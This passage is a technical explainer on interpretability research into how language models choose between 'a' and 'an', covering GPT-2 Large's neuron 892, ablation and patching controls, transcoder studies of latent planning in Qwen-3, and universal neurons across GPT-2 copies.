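Later neurons can also reduce the effect of removing a neuron. Suppose neuron 892 adds 2 to the logit of " an" and a neuron in layer 33 responds by subtracting 1.4. Removing neuron 892 removes the response too, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP often made up for at least a tenth of a removed head's direct effect, but different neurons did this on different texts.

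In this example, the opposition was already present before the neuron was switched off, so nothing switches on to replace it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way. They changed the activation of the main true-or-false neurons in four models by graded doses and measured the contribution of later components. Of 81 components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the dose, whereas a backup should do nothing until the dose passes some threshold. Fifty-two of these 68 worked against the main neurons. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the response at two others fairly well.

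Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response to normalisation, while Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation can offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. The two figures are shares of different quantities. Ahmad and colleagues also measured a difference between logits, which is less sensitive to σ, and they swapped activations instead of removing them.

Their results cover one task, and they chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Gong and colleagues, by contrast, describe the IOI backups as dormant. They prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component while the main component is in place. They therefore measure each candidate's effect with and without the main component, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows when the main component is removed. On the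 IOI circuit, this method distinguished the known backups from other heads far better than methods that use only the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit, and all seven that followed their rule were already working against the main heads before any ablation.

The two accounts predict different results for neuron 892. A component that steadily opposes the neuron would weaken its effect both when a researcher patches it into the lemon run and when they remove it from the apple run. A dormant backup for " an" would hide only the effect of removal and leave the patching result largely intact. Doing both tests on the same prompts would help distinguish the accounts. Gong and colleagues' method would need two runs for each of the 20,480 neurons in layers 32 to 35, plus runs for the attention heads.

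### Controls for a claim about one neuron

Yavuz recommends reporting the original margin and a control that replaces activations with values from other inputs, in addition to the usual random-neuron control. For neuron 892, this means replacing its activation on the apple prompt with its value from an "orange" prompt, which should leave " an" in place, and with its value from a "lemon" prompt, which should weaken " an". If the orange value weakens " an" as much as the lemon value does, the neuron responds to apples, not to the article.

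Another control tests whether the size of the change is enough to explain the damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies it to whole blocks of a vision model, using changes as large as the ablation but unrelated to what the block computed. Zeroing a neuron subtracts activation × w_out from the residual stream, so the single-neuron version subtracts a vector of the same length in a random direction.

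| What to report | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Patching in and removal, on the same set of prompts | Treating a neuron that can produce the word as one that the model needs |
| Replacement values from prompts with the same article and with the other one | A constant neuron, or one that responds to a particular noun |
| Results for zero, mean and resampling ablation | A result that depends on one unusual replacement value |
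| Many random neurons from the same layer, including some that are equally active | An effect that any active neuron would have |
| Random changes of the same size | Damage that comes only from the size of the change |
| Removal with later layers and σ frozen, then with both free to respond | A small effect that is due to self-repair |
| The original logit difference for every prompt | A change of answer that only reflects a narrow lead |
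| The change in loss where neither article follows | General damage to the model |

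## Finding what makes the neuron fire

Neuron 892 only adds " an" to the prediction when its weighted input is high, so explaining the word choice also requires finding where that input comes from. The residual stream is a sum, so the neuron's input can be split by source in the same way as a logit:

weighted input = b + (w_in · c₁ + w_in · c₂ + …) / σ

Each c is something already in the stream, either the embedding or the output of an earlier attention head or MLP. σ is the standard deviation in the normalisation just before the neuron's own MLP. A positive term pushes the neuron towards firing and a negative term pushes it away.

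### Preparation from layer 16

A reader of the original post asked what feeds into the neuron. Miller replied that he and Neo had looked at this only briefly, by plotting the dot product of the residual stream with the neuron's input weights throughout the model. He concluded that the input that activates the neuron doesn't start to build up until layer 16 and that no single layer is especially responsible, which is partly why they went no further.

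This can be consistent with the patching results, in which the attention in layer 26 stood out, because patching only detects differences between the two prompts, while the neuron's total input also includes everything they share. Suppose layers 16 to 30 each add 0.5 to the input on the apple prompt. If layer 26 subtracts 2 on the lemon prompt while the other layers still add 0.5, it accounts for the whole difference between the prompts without standing out on the apple prompt. Subtracting each layer's term on the lemon prompt from its term on the apple prompt would reveal such a difference.

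Miller also noticed that the dot product jumps after the MLP in layer 31. The jump can't help make the neuron fire, because the neuron reads the stream before that MLP writes to it. He attributes the jump almost entirely to the neuron's own output, which would mean its input weights and output vector point in similar directions. The input weights are also congruent with " an", though less so than the output vector. He therefore thinks neuron 892 is at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron, which detects a push towards " an" and strengthens it.

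For example, suppose a neuron's input weights measure how much of some direction the stream contains, its constant is −1, and its output vector is twice that direction. If the stream contains 4 units, the weighted input is 3 and the activation is almost exactly 3, so the neuron adds 6 units, amplifying the signal to 10. If the stream contains only 0.5 units, the weighted input is −0.5 and GELU returns −0.15, so the neuron subtracts about 0.3 units, reducing the signal to about 0.2.

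In the models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, later neurons tend to weaken the direction they detect, so a boosting neuron this late would be unusual there. But those models have gated neurons, unlike GPT-2, so GPT-2 may differ.

If neuron 892 is partly an amplifier, earlier layers had already begun to favour " an", and the neuron explains less of the choice than its 50 per cent recovery suggests. Any such earlier signal was too weak to put " an" ahead, since the logit lens shows " a" leading until layer 31.

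### From neurons to the heads that feed them

Neo and colleagues turned this kind of tracing into a procedure for next-token neurons in general. They concentrated on attention heads, whose outputs are hard to interpret directly. If a head activates a neuron that promotes a known word, the neuron gives a clue to what the head is doing. In GPT-2 Large, they proceeded as follows:

1. Score each neuron by its highest congruence with any token, and take the top 40 in each of the last five layers. The neurons most congruent with each token tend to be in the later layers.
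2. Run 10,000 prompts from the Pile and keep the 20 that activate each neuron most at any position.
3. Cut words from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron keeps at least 80 per cent of its original activation. Discard prompts that are still longer than 100 tokens.
4. For each prompt, take the dot product of every head's output with the neuron's input weights. Call a head active if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average head's.
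5. Select heads that are active on 25 to 75 per cent of a neuron's prompts. Show GPT-4 the active and inactive prompts and ask it to explain the difference.
6. Find ten new prompts that strongly activate the neuron. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and ask it to predict whether the head is active on each.

The third step reduced a long news article about a baseball team to "while baseball stadiums can come and", a phrase after which the neuron promotes "go". Shortening the prompts makes them easier to compare, but it may remove distant context that supplied up to a fifth of the neuron's activation. Different attention heads may also drive the neuron before and after the cut.

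The first step is less strict than Miller and Neo's second search, because it doesn't require a neuron to favour one token over all others. A neuron that promotes both " though" and " however" could qualify. The threshold in the fourth step is relative, so some heads can count as active even if the neuron's input comes mostly from MLPs. GPT-2 Large has 20 heads per layer, so 640 heads can feed a neuron in layer 31. If their scores followed a normal distribution, about 15 would count as active on any prompt.

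All 20 prompts activate the neuron strongly, so the procedure compares cases where the neuron fires with each other, not with cases where it stays off. For neuron 892, the procedure might distinguish " an" before a fruit from " an" in a set phrase, but not explain why the neuron is more active after "apple tree" than after "lemon tree".

### The "as" neuron

One neuron in GPT-2 promotes "as". One attention head is active when the neuron fires in "will be available as early as" and "would reach as high as", but not in "other kinds of work, such as" or "whatever he wants so long as".

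The neuron has to fire one token before the word it promotes, so the head's outputs at "early" and "such" are the ones to compare. Suppose the heads' scores average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, which puts the threshold at 0.9. If the head scores 2.5 at "early" and 0.3 at "such", it is active only at "early". The neuron fires strongly at both tokens, so at "such" it must get its input from other heads or MLPs.

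GPT-4 explained the head's activity as "Phrases indicating an approximate point in time, a potential range", or a comparison with some speed or level. Neo and colleagues describe a simpler pattern, in which "as" is followed by an adjective and another "as". The head may simply respond to any earlier "as" and help to repeat it, which would also fit these four examples. One could test this with "as polite as", which involves neither time nor quantity, and with "As a student, she liked subjects such as", which has an earlier "as" but no comparison.

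Different heads can also activate the same neuron in different contexts. Neuron 364 in layer 31 promotes "number". One head activates it in rankings such as "peaked at number one", and another in phrases such as "passport number". Finding one head that activates a neuron therefore may not explain every time it fires.

### How well the explanations predict

Neo and colleagues scored each explanation by GPT-4's predictions on the ten new prompts. They describe the score as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, but their formula is

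score = ½ × [TP / (TP + FP) + TN / (TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of prompts that GPT-4 correctly classifies as active and inactive, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly classifies as active and inactive. The first fraction is therefore precision, and the second is negative predictive value, the equivalent for "inactive" answers. The true positive rate would be TP / (TP + FN), and the true negative rate would be TN / (TN + FP).

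Suppose the head is active on eight of the ten prompts, and GPT-4 labels four of those eight as active and the remaining six prompts as inactive. The formula gives ½ × (4/4 + 2/6), or 0.67, while the average of the two rates is ½ × (4/8 + 2/2), or 0.75.

The difference matters more when GPT-4 gives the same answer every time. If it calls all ten prompts active and seven of them are, the second fraction in the formula is 0/0. The researchers then use the other fraction alone, which gives 0.7 for an explanation that doesn't separate active prompts from inactive ones. The average of the two rates would be 0.5. This rule fits the printed formula better than the description in the text, but it isn't certain which version they calculated.

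Random guessing scores about 0.5 on average with either version. The mean score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575 when GPT-4 was given 20 prompts, 0.571 with 10 and 0.565 with 30. On a balanced set of ten prompts, 0.575 means fewer than six correct answers. Most explanations therefore can't have been much better than guesses, although a few could have been very good.

Ten prompts are too few to identify good explanations reliably. Someone guessing at random gets at least eight out of ten right about once in 18 attempts, so some explanations will score highly by luck. The published examples are plausible, but a high-scoring explanation would need a second test on new prompts.

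As a baseline, Neo and colleagues applied the procedure to 20 random neurons from each of the last five layers. The skewness of the scores was −0.13 for next-token neurons and +0.23 for random ones. A negative value means the longer tail is towards low scores. Skewness describes the shape of a distribution around its mean, so it can't show that the explanations work, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't sufficient. They add that the mean score was higher than the random baseline in every model they tested, and that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, found significant differences.

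They tested five models in all:

| Model | Layers searched | Word promoted | Context in which one head feeds the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Last 3 | "on" | "and so on" |
| GPT-2 Medium | Last 4 | "but" | "no choice but" |
| GPT-2 Large | Last 5 | "together" | "Taken together" at the start of a sentence |
| Pythia 160M | Last 3 | "about" | "little is known about" |
| Pythia 1.4B | Last 4 | "at" | "lives are at stake" |

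These results make it unlikely that the pattern is peculiar to GPT-2 Large. However, the only random-neuron baseline described comes from that model, so the comparisons for the other four partly reflect differences between models. Removing those differences would require a baseline of random neurons from each model.

Some low scores may be due to errors by GPT-4. It did badly on heads that are active when a phrase is repeated and the neuron's word followed its first occurrence. Each prompt repeats a different phrase, so the prompts have no words or topic in common. For one such head, GPT-4 suggested that the active prompts contained "a more complex context or multiple ideas". Sometimes it pointed to their greater length, which is often a side effect of the shortening step.

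The researchers studied only the strongest activations. They also acknowledge that they used at most 30 prompts per neuron and studied only short prompts and neurons for whole words. They gave GPT-4 no worked examples, though these might have improved its explanations.

### Switching off the heads

A high dot product shows that a head pushes a neuron towards firing, but it doesn't show that the push affects the predicted word. To test this, Neo and colleagues set individual heads to zero and measured the probability of the neuron's token. In all three sizes of GPT-2 tested, the probability fell more on prompts where the head was active than on those where it was inactive. The differences were statistically significant, with p-values from about 10⁻⁵ in GPT-2 Small to 10⁻²³ in GPT-2 Large.

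The falls were small compared with the original probabilities. A tiny p-value can come from a small effect measured many times, so it doesn't show that any one head matters much. The researchers suggest that other heads are active in the same contexts, or that backup heads make up for the loss.

This experiment removed the heads and left the neurons in place, and a head can affect the word without going through the neuron. A head that writes strongly on a prompt is more likely both to count as active and to cause damage when removed, whatever route its influence takes. The result therefore supports a link between the heads and the words, but not specifically the path through the next-token neurons.

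To test that path, one could remove the head again while holding the neuron at its original activation. If removing the head normally lowers the word's logit by 0.5, but lowers it by 0.4 with the neuron held fixed, only about 0.1 of the 0.5 drop passes through the neuron. If the logit no longer falls when the neuron is held fixed, nearly all of the drop passes through it.

### MLPs also feed late neurons

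Scoring only attention heads leaves out a large part of a late neuron's input. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, used the same kind of dot product on GPT-2 Large but included the MLPs. They studied 1,350 questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each group, they found the 100 MLP neurons that most promoted the answer, then ranked the layers that activated them.

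Attention in layer 26 ranked first for languages, capitals and countries, the layer 26 MLP for colours and numbers, and attention in layer 17 for months. Every group's top ten included several MLPs. Of the 60 entries in the six lists, 59 were from layers 17 to 29, which fits Miller's observation that preparation for neuron 892 starts around layer 16. Layer 26 also stood out in the apple-and-lemon patching, so its attention heads may carry many kinds of information to the final position.

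Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons that promote the answer "value neurons" and those that help activate them "query neurons". They traced attention outputs back to query neurons in earlier MLPs. Setting the top 1,000 of these query neurons (about 0.5 per cent of GPT-2 Large's neurons) to zero for each question lowered the probability of the right answer by 95 per cent on average. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by about 1 per cent.

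The random control doesn't show that the selected neurons are specific to the answer. Yu and Ananiadou note that the earliest MLPs play a large role in GPT-2, and removing important neurons there could simply destroy information about the question's words that later layers need.

Query neurons were also harder to interpret. When the researchers compared the neurons' output vectors with the vocabulary, most value neurons matched words related to the answer, but only a few query neurons did. This is not surprising, because an earlier neuron only has to write something that a later component can use, and that need not resemble any word.

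### Tracing the input back to the words

In the first layer, it is possible to trace a neuron's input all the way back to the text, because no earlier MLP has transformed it. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, did this for six first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention over much of the preceding text. Their combined effect on a neuron is approximately

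input from the six heads ≈ Σ (weight for position i) × (contribution of the token at position i)

The position weights decline slowly with distance. Each token's contribution to the neuron is calculated from the model's weights and a scaling factor for each head, which Gibson measured on a single "calibration text". The formula can then rank every token in the vocabulary by how much it would activate the neuron.

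For neuron 704, tokens such as "favour", "centre" and "behaviour" had strongly positive contributions, while "color", "center" and "defense" had strongly negative ones. The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It had not fired on the calibration text, so a list of top-activating passages from that text could not have revealed this.

On 1,000 random web texts, the median correlation between the estimated and actual input from the six heads was 0.95. The estimate was systematically too low on a passage from the Bible, which has an unusual density of common words such as "the" and "of". Gibson fixed the current token as "the" and tested the formula only on first-layer neurons. The formula can't be applied directly to neuron 892, whose input has passed through 31 earlier MLPs.

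In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use gradients, which lets them trace deeper neurons. They run Llama 3.1 8B normally, then calculate gradients while holding constant the scale in each normalisation, the factor by which each activation function multiplies its input, and the attention weights. They also halve the gradient wherever two varying quantities are multiplied together, as in a gated neuron, to avoid counting the same effect twice. They then score each component as in attribution patching, but when there is no second prompt to compare, they use the component's activation instead of the difference in activations.

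The method needs one backward pass for each score of the whole model, and it also provides weights for the connections between individual neurons. Arora and colleagues tested it on questions that require working out which state a city is in before naming the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons that map the city to its state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

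No later study appears to have traced neuron 892 in this way. On the apple-and-lemon pair, one could use the neuron's weighted input as the target instead of a logit, then patch the highest-scoring earlier neurons and check whether neuron 892's activation changes as predicted. This could show which neurons at "apple" contribute through layer 26's attention heads, but not why those heads attend to "apple", because the gradient calculation holds the attention weights fixed.

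## How larger models choose between a and an

Neuron 892 raises the logit of " an", but an earlier part of the model has to supply the information that a vowel sound is coming. Miller and Neo wrote in *We found an neuron in GPT-2* that they "still don't have a full answer" to how GPT-2 as a whole makes the choice.

A larger model may choose the noun first and then the article that fits it. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, gave an example in a comment quoted below the company's blog post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025). When a user asks what you call someone who studies the stars, Anthropic's model Claude answers "An astronomer". According to Olah, Claude arrives at "astronomer" first and works backwards to "An". Anthropic left this example out of its paper, and the comment gives no measurements.

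Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied the same choice in detail in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They say that a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word later on.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

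After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin". This alone isn't backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was. In "an accountant", by contrast, the choice of "an" depends on the word that follows it.

### How often models of each size write "an"

Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 prompts that describe a profession or an object and stop before the article, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105. Each prompt starts with one completed example from the same set, because without an example the models often continued with something other than an article.

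A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen report recall for each article separately:

| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Above 80% | 0%, since they always predict "a" |
| 4B and 8B | Above 80% | In between, rising with size |
| 14B | Above 80% | Above 80% |

The smaller models might have failed because they couldn't predict the noun. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right article, the models generally produced the intended noun more than 60 per cent of the time. But the article is itself a hint, since "an" rules out most nouns.

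A second task gives clearer evidence. The prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" calls for "is 1", so the verb depends on a number that the model hasn't written yet. The small models wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb.

All these models had received instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. From 1.7B parameters upwards, the untuned base versions had somewhat higher recall of "an", so the size at which a model succeeds depends partly on its training.

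### From "accountant" to " an"

To find out how the models choose the article, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to imitate one of the model's MLPs. It takes the MLP's input h and tries to reproduce its output:

z = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

approximate MLP output = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one transcoder feature. A feature has the same parts as a neuron: a set of input weights (a row of W_enc), an activation, and an output vector (a column of W_dec). Each layer has 163,840 features, 32 times the number of neurons in a layer of GPT-2 Large. Training penalises activity, so only a few features are active on any text. The aim is for each feature to respond to a single recognisable concept.

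Unlike a neuron, a feature belongs to the transcoder rather than the language model. Its output vector may represent something that many neurons produce together, and the transcoder's imitation of the MLP always has some error that no feature explains. To change a feature in the real model, researchers add (new activation − old activation) × output vector to the MLP's output.

Hanna and Ameisen calculated how strongly each active feature directly raised each later feature and each logit, while holding the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed. They then grouped similar features by hand. On the prompt about financial records, they found this chain in the 14B model:

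1. Features for accounting are active at "is", although the word "accountant" has not appeared.
2. These activate features that promote "acc", the start of the word.
3. The features for the planned word activate others that promote " an".

The features in the last step resemble next-token neurons such as neuron 892, because their output vectors directly raise the logit of an article. The accounting features instead represent the noun. They also respond when the noun appears in ordinary text, not only when the model is about to write it.

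### Changing the planned word

Such a chain is a hypothesis about the model, so Hanna and Ameisen tested it by intervening on the model. To count as a planning feature, a feature had to be active at the last token of the prompt. It also had to either promote the planned word (or the start of it) or have that word appear in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

They set the planning features to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly, and multiplied the features by five on prompts that it had got wrong. For "an" prompts, zeroing the features lowered the probability of the right article, and multiplying them raised it drastically. For "a" prompts, neither change had much effect.

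Multiplying also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they have a similar mechanism but don't use it reliably. Both had far fewer planning features active on the "an" prompts they got wrong than on those they got right. The 0.6B and 1.7B models rarely had any active.

As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally hurt performance, but multiplying them did not help. The control matches the number of features but not the size of the change, so it is weak evidence about zeroing. The improvement from multiplying the original features is more convincing, since general disruption is unlikely to push a model towards the rarer article.

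Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference between the articles to the models' strong default, "a". If a model loses its features for "doctor", it still produces "a", which is correct. It needs the planned word mainly to override that default and produce "an".

Measuring the effect as a change in probability probably exaggerates the difference. Suppose that the model chooses only between "a" and "an", and that planning features add 1 logit to the correct article's lead. If "a" leads by 4 logits, removing the features lowers its probability from 98 to 95 per cent. If "an" leads by only 0.5 logits, removing them lowers its probability from 62 to 38 per cent. Measuring changes in the logit difference instead would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

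### Testing the step in between

The features that promote " an" might not be necessary. If an accounting feature's output vector also pointed slightly towards " an", and another part of the model made both articles more likely, " an" would score higher than " a" without any intermediate step.

To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while freezing all the other features at their original activations, so that a change in a planning feature could affect the logits only directly. Zeroing the planning features did less harm than before, and multiplying their activations lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it.

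The difference between the two experiments comes from later features that respond to the planning features. The obvious candidates are the features that raise the logit for " an", because the planning features activate them. But freezing everything at once doesn't show how much of the difference they account for. Freezing only those features and leaving the rest free to respond could measure that.

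In another experiment, Hanna and Ameisen turned up the planning features while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. This also suggests that the planning features don't promote an article by themselves.

### Whether "an accountant" is a single unit

The model might treat "an accountant" as a single word that spans several tokens. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first syllable of a word, and would involve no planning.

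Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in the task with "is" and "are", where it is much less plausible that the model stores "is 1 dog left" as a unit. Models with 8B or more parameters chose the right verb every time. Features for the number 1 activated features that promote "is", and changing the number features affected the choice of "is" much as in the article task.

This makes planning more plausible for articles too, but it doesn't rule out stored phrases. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article in the prompt, the best models still produced the intended noun 30 to 40 per cent of the time. This is some evidence against stored phrases, because it shows that the models can retrieve the noun without its usual article. A more direct test would put an adjective between the article and the noun. If the features for "accountant" are active but the context calls for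 "a qualified accountant", a model that stores "an accountant" as a unit should be more likely to choose "an" by mistake.

### Other languages

The results were weaker in Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. Hanna and Ameisen used 411 descriptions, such as one of a sea animal with eight tentacles, for which the answer is "el pulpo" (the octopus). Recall of the less common article, "la", improved with model size but never exceeded 60 per cent. Changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because few were active. The active ones tended to respond to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is not very capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

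Chinese has no articles, but it places a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words, then replaced the planning features in one sentence with those from another. The models switched to the other sentence's measure word in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, and larger models generally switched more often. Freezing the other features cut the effect by about half.

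These circuits often lacked features for individual measure words, so a model may not always need a dedicated component, like the features for " an", to connect a planned noun to the word before it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's features promote them directly.

### A simpler test on 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested the choice of article without transcoders. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. For each pair they calculated a steering vector:

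v = 1.5 × (average activation on "heart" questions − average activation on "eye" questions)

Adding v to the residual stream at a single position near the end of an "eye" question, in one of the middle layers, made the models answer "heart" more often. They also wrote "a" more often and "an" less often, although the article comes before the noun. This happened in all 23 models, which came from four families and had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

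Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never predicted "an", which seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' results for small models. Differences in the prompts may explain much of this. Maar and colleagues started every prompt with one example of each article, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", while Hanna and Ameisen gave one random example, which would contain "a" about three times in four. Kramár and colleagues had also found that adding an example of each article greatly improved their models' choices. Maar and colleagues also kept only questions that at least two of three fairly small models could answer. Finally, a shift in how often a model writes "an" is easier to achieve than high recall.

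A steering vector contains every average difference between the two sets of questions. "Eye" always takes "an", so the vector could include a separate signal for the article, which would change "an" to "a" without involving the noun.

Maar and colleagues addressed a similar worry in a small test of verbs on Gemma3 27B. In one prompt, there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, so the answer is "are 3". Steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When they added "is" to the prompt instead, the model never wrote "1". The vector must therefore have carried information about the number as well as the verb, at least on this prompt, where the effect was unusually large.

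### The precedent in rhyming couplets

Hanna and Ameisen took their two conditions from earlier work on rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a transcoder with 30 million features, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

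Suppressing the "rabbit" features tended to make the model end with "habit" and change the words leading up to it. When the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan.

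Planning a whole line seems to be much rarer in open models than planning one word ahead. In the larger Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen could switch a couplet to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make that rhyme easier to reach, so the researchers found forward planning but little backward planning.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no sign of a plan at the line break. Replacing a model's entire state at that point with the state from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation of it.

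In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could decode the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in three model families. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information, while the other models continued to use the rhyming word in the first line. Finding information at a position therefore doesn't show that the model uses it from there, which also matters for a word like "apple" that is already in the prompt.

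### What this implies for GPT-2 Large

GPT-2 Large is bigger than one of the two Qwen-3 models that always answered "a" and smaller than the other, yet it ranked " an" first on Miller and Neo's apple prompt. That prompt was easier because it contains the word "apple", while the Qwen-3 models had to infer "accountant" from a description. Miller and Neo also picked their prompt because it produced " an", whereas Hanna and Ameisen measured recall over 105 prompts.

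The Qwen-3 results make it more plausible that neuron 892 is the last step in a similar chain, in which information about the noun activates a component that promotes " an". The attention in layer 26 of GPT-2 Large may supply that information. But no one has shown that the model has a planning feature, meaning a representation that causes it to write both " an" and the noun that follows.

GPT-2 Large could choose the right article without having planned the noun. Its attention heads might pass on only the information that the tree's name starts with a vowel sound, which would be enough to activate neuron 892. After writing " an", the model could attend to "apple" a second time to find the noun.

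Patching could help to distinguish these explanations. One could copy the output of layer 26's attention at "picked" from the apple run into the lemon run, add " an" to the lemon prompt, and compare the probability that " apple" comes next with and without the patch. If the patch raises that probability, the attention carries information about the noun and not just its first sound.

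## Looking for the same neurons in other models

The evidence about neuron 892 comes from a single set of weights. Another model might choose between " a" and " an" with a similar neuron, with several neurons that share the work, or in a different way altogether. There are three kinds of model to compare with GPT-2 Large:

- A model of the same design, trained again from different random weights. This shows whether a neuron is an accident of one training run.
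- A larger or smaller model of the same family. Its abilities may differ as well as its size. Miller and Neo couldn't find a prompt for which GPT-2 Small ranked " an" first, so it makes sense to check for the behaviour before looking for the neuron.
- A model with a different architecture. Its neurons may follow a different formula, and its training text and vocabulary usually differ too.

### What to match instead of the number

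A neuron's number only records its place in a list. Swapping neurons 892 and 893 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, along with their input weights, constants and output vectors, would only change the order in which the layer adds up its 5,120 contributions, so the model's predictions would stay the same on every text. Any other order would work equally well, so a second training run is no more likely to put a neuron for " an" in position 892 than in any other position. The layer number is a little more informative, because a neuron can't use the output of later layers. But GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so it has no layer 31.

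One can instead match neurons by running both models on the same text and checking whether a neuron in one model fires in the same places as a neuron in the other.

The alternative is to match neurons by the tokens they promote. A neuron's scores for individual tokens can be compared across models, but the entries of its output vector can't, because each model learns its own directions for the residual stream. If both models have the token " an", one can check whether each has a neuron whose output vector points strongly towards it.

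Two neurons can match by what they promote but not by what they fire on. For example, both might promote " an", one before names of fruit and the other in set phrases such as "for an hour".

### Five copies of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons across models by what they fire on. They ran five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium on 100 million tokens from the Pile. Copies of the same size differed only in their random starting weights. For every neuron in one copy, they calculated the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in each of the other four copies of that size. Storing all the activations for two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running totals instead.

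The best match among 98,304 neurons will always correlate to some extent, so the researchers needed a baseline. They multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix to produce artificial units, each a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. Together, the mixtures carry nearly the same information as the layer. If they matched neurons in another copy as well as the real neurons did, there would be nothing special about individual neurons.

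The excess correlation of a neuron is the average, over the other four copies, of

(highest correlation with a real neuron) − (highest correlation with a mixture)

For example, if a neuron's best matches in the four copies have correlations of 0.85, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85, and the best mixtures reach 0.30, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.30, its excess correlation is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no threshold is principled. They also ran the test on Pythia-160M:

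| Model | Neurons in all | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

(The count for GPT-2 Medium works out at 1.27 per cent, slightly above the percentage they print.)

One explanation they offer is that universal neurons become rarer as models grow. But Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 Small and less than a third of its share of universal neurons, so size can't be the only cause. The two models also differ in their training text, in how they represent positions, and in dropout, which only GPT-2 used. GPT-2 Small also has more neurons with similar weights, which may give each neuron more chances of a good match.

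Universal neurons had similarly strong matches across the copies. The best match's correlation was, on average, only 0.105 higher in the most similar copy than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

Universal neurons are usually off and occasionally very active. Neuron 892 seems to behave similarly, since its activation exceeded 10 at most at about 1,500 of the 10 million positions in Miller and Neo's corpus test. It is unknown whether neuron 892 is universal, because the study of universal neurons included no copies of GPT-2 Large.

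Most of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined had a clear interpretation. The most common type fires on a particular word or part of a word. Some of these neurons distinguish between a token that stands alone, one that begins a longer word and one inside a word, such as the "an" in "an", "anagram" and "gigantism". Unlike neuron 892, they respond to a token that is already in the text. Other universal neurons fire on a letter and tokens that begin with it, after a comma, at certain positions in the text, or on places in Canada or Japan.

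### Roles that recur without the same neuron

The low percentages might suggest that most of what researchers learn about one model's neurons is useless for the next. But when Gurnee and colleagues looked at what neurons promote, they found a pattern that was much more stable. They compared each neuron's output vector with every token in the vocabulary and identified three types:

- A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small set of tokens, such as years from 1700 to 2050, and leaves most others nearly unchanged.
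- A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a small set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two. One example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

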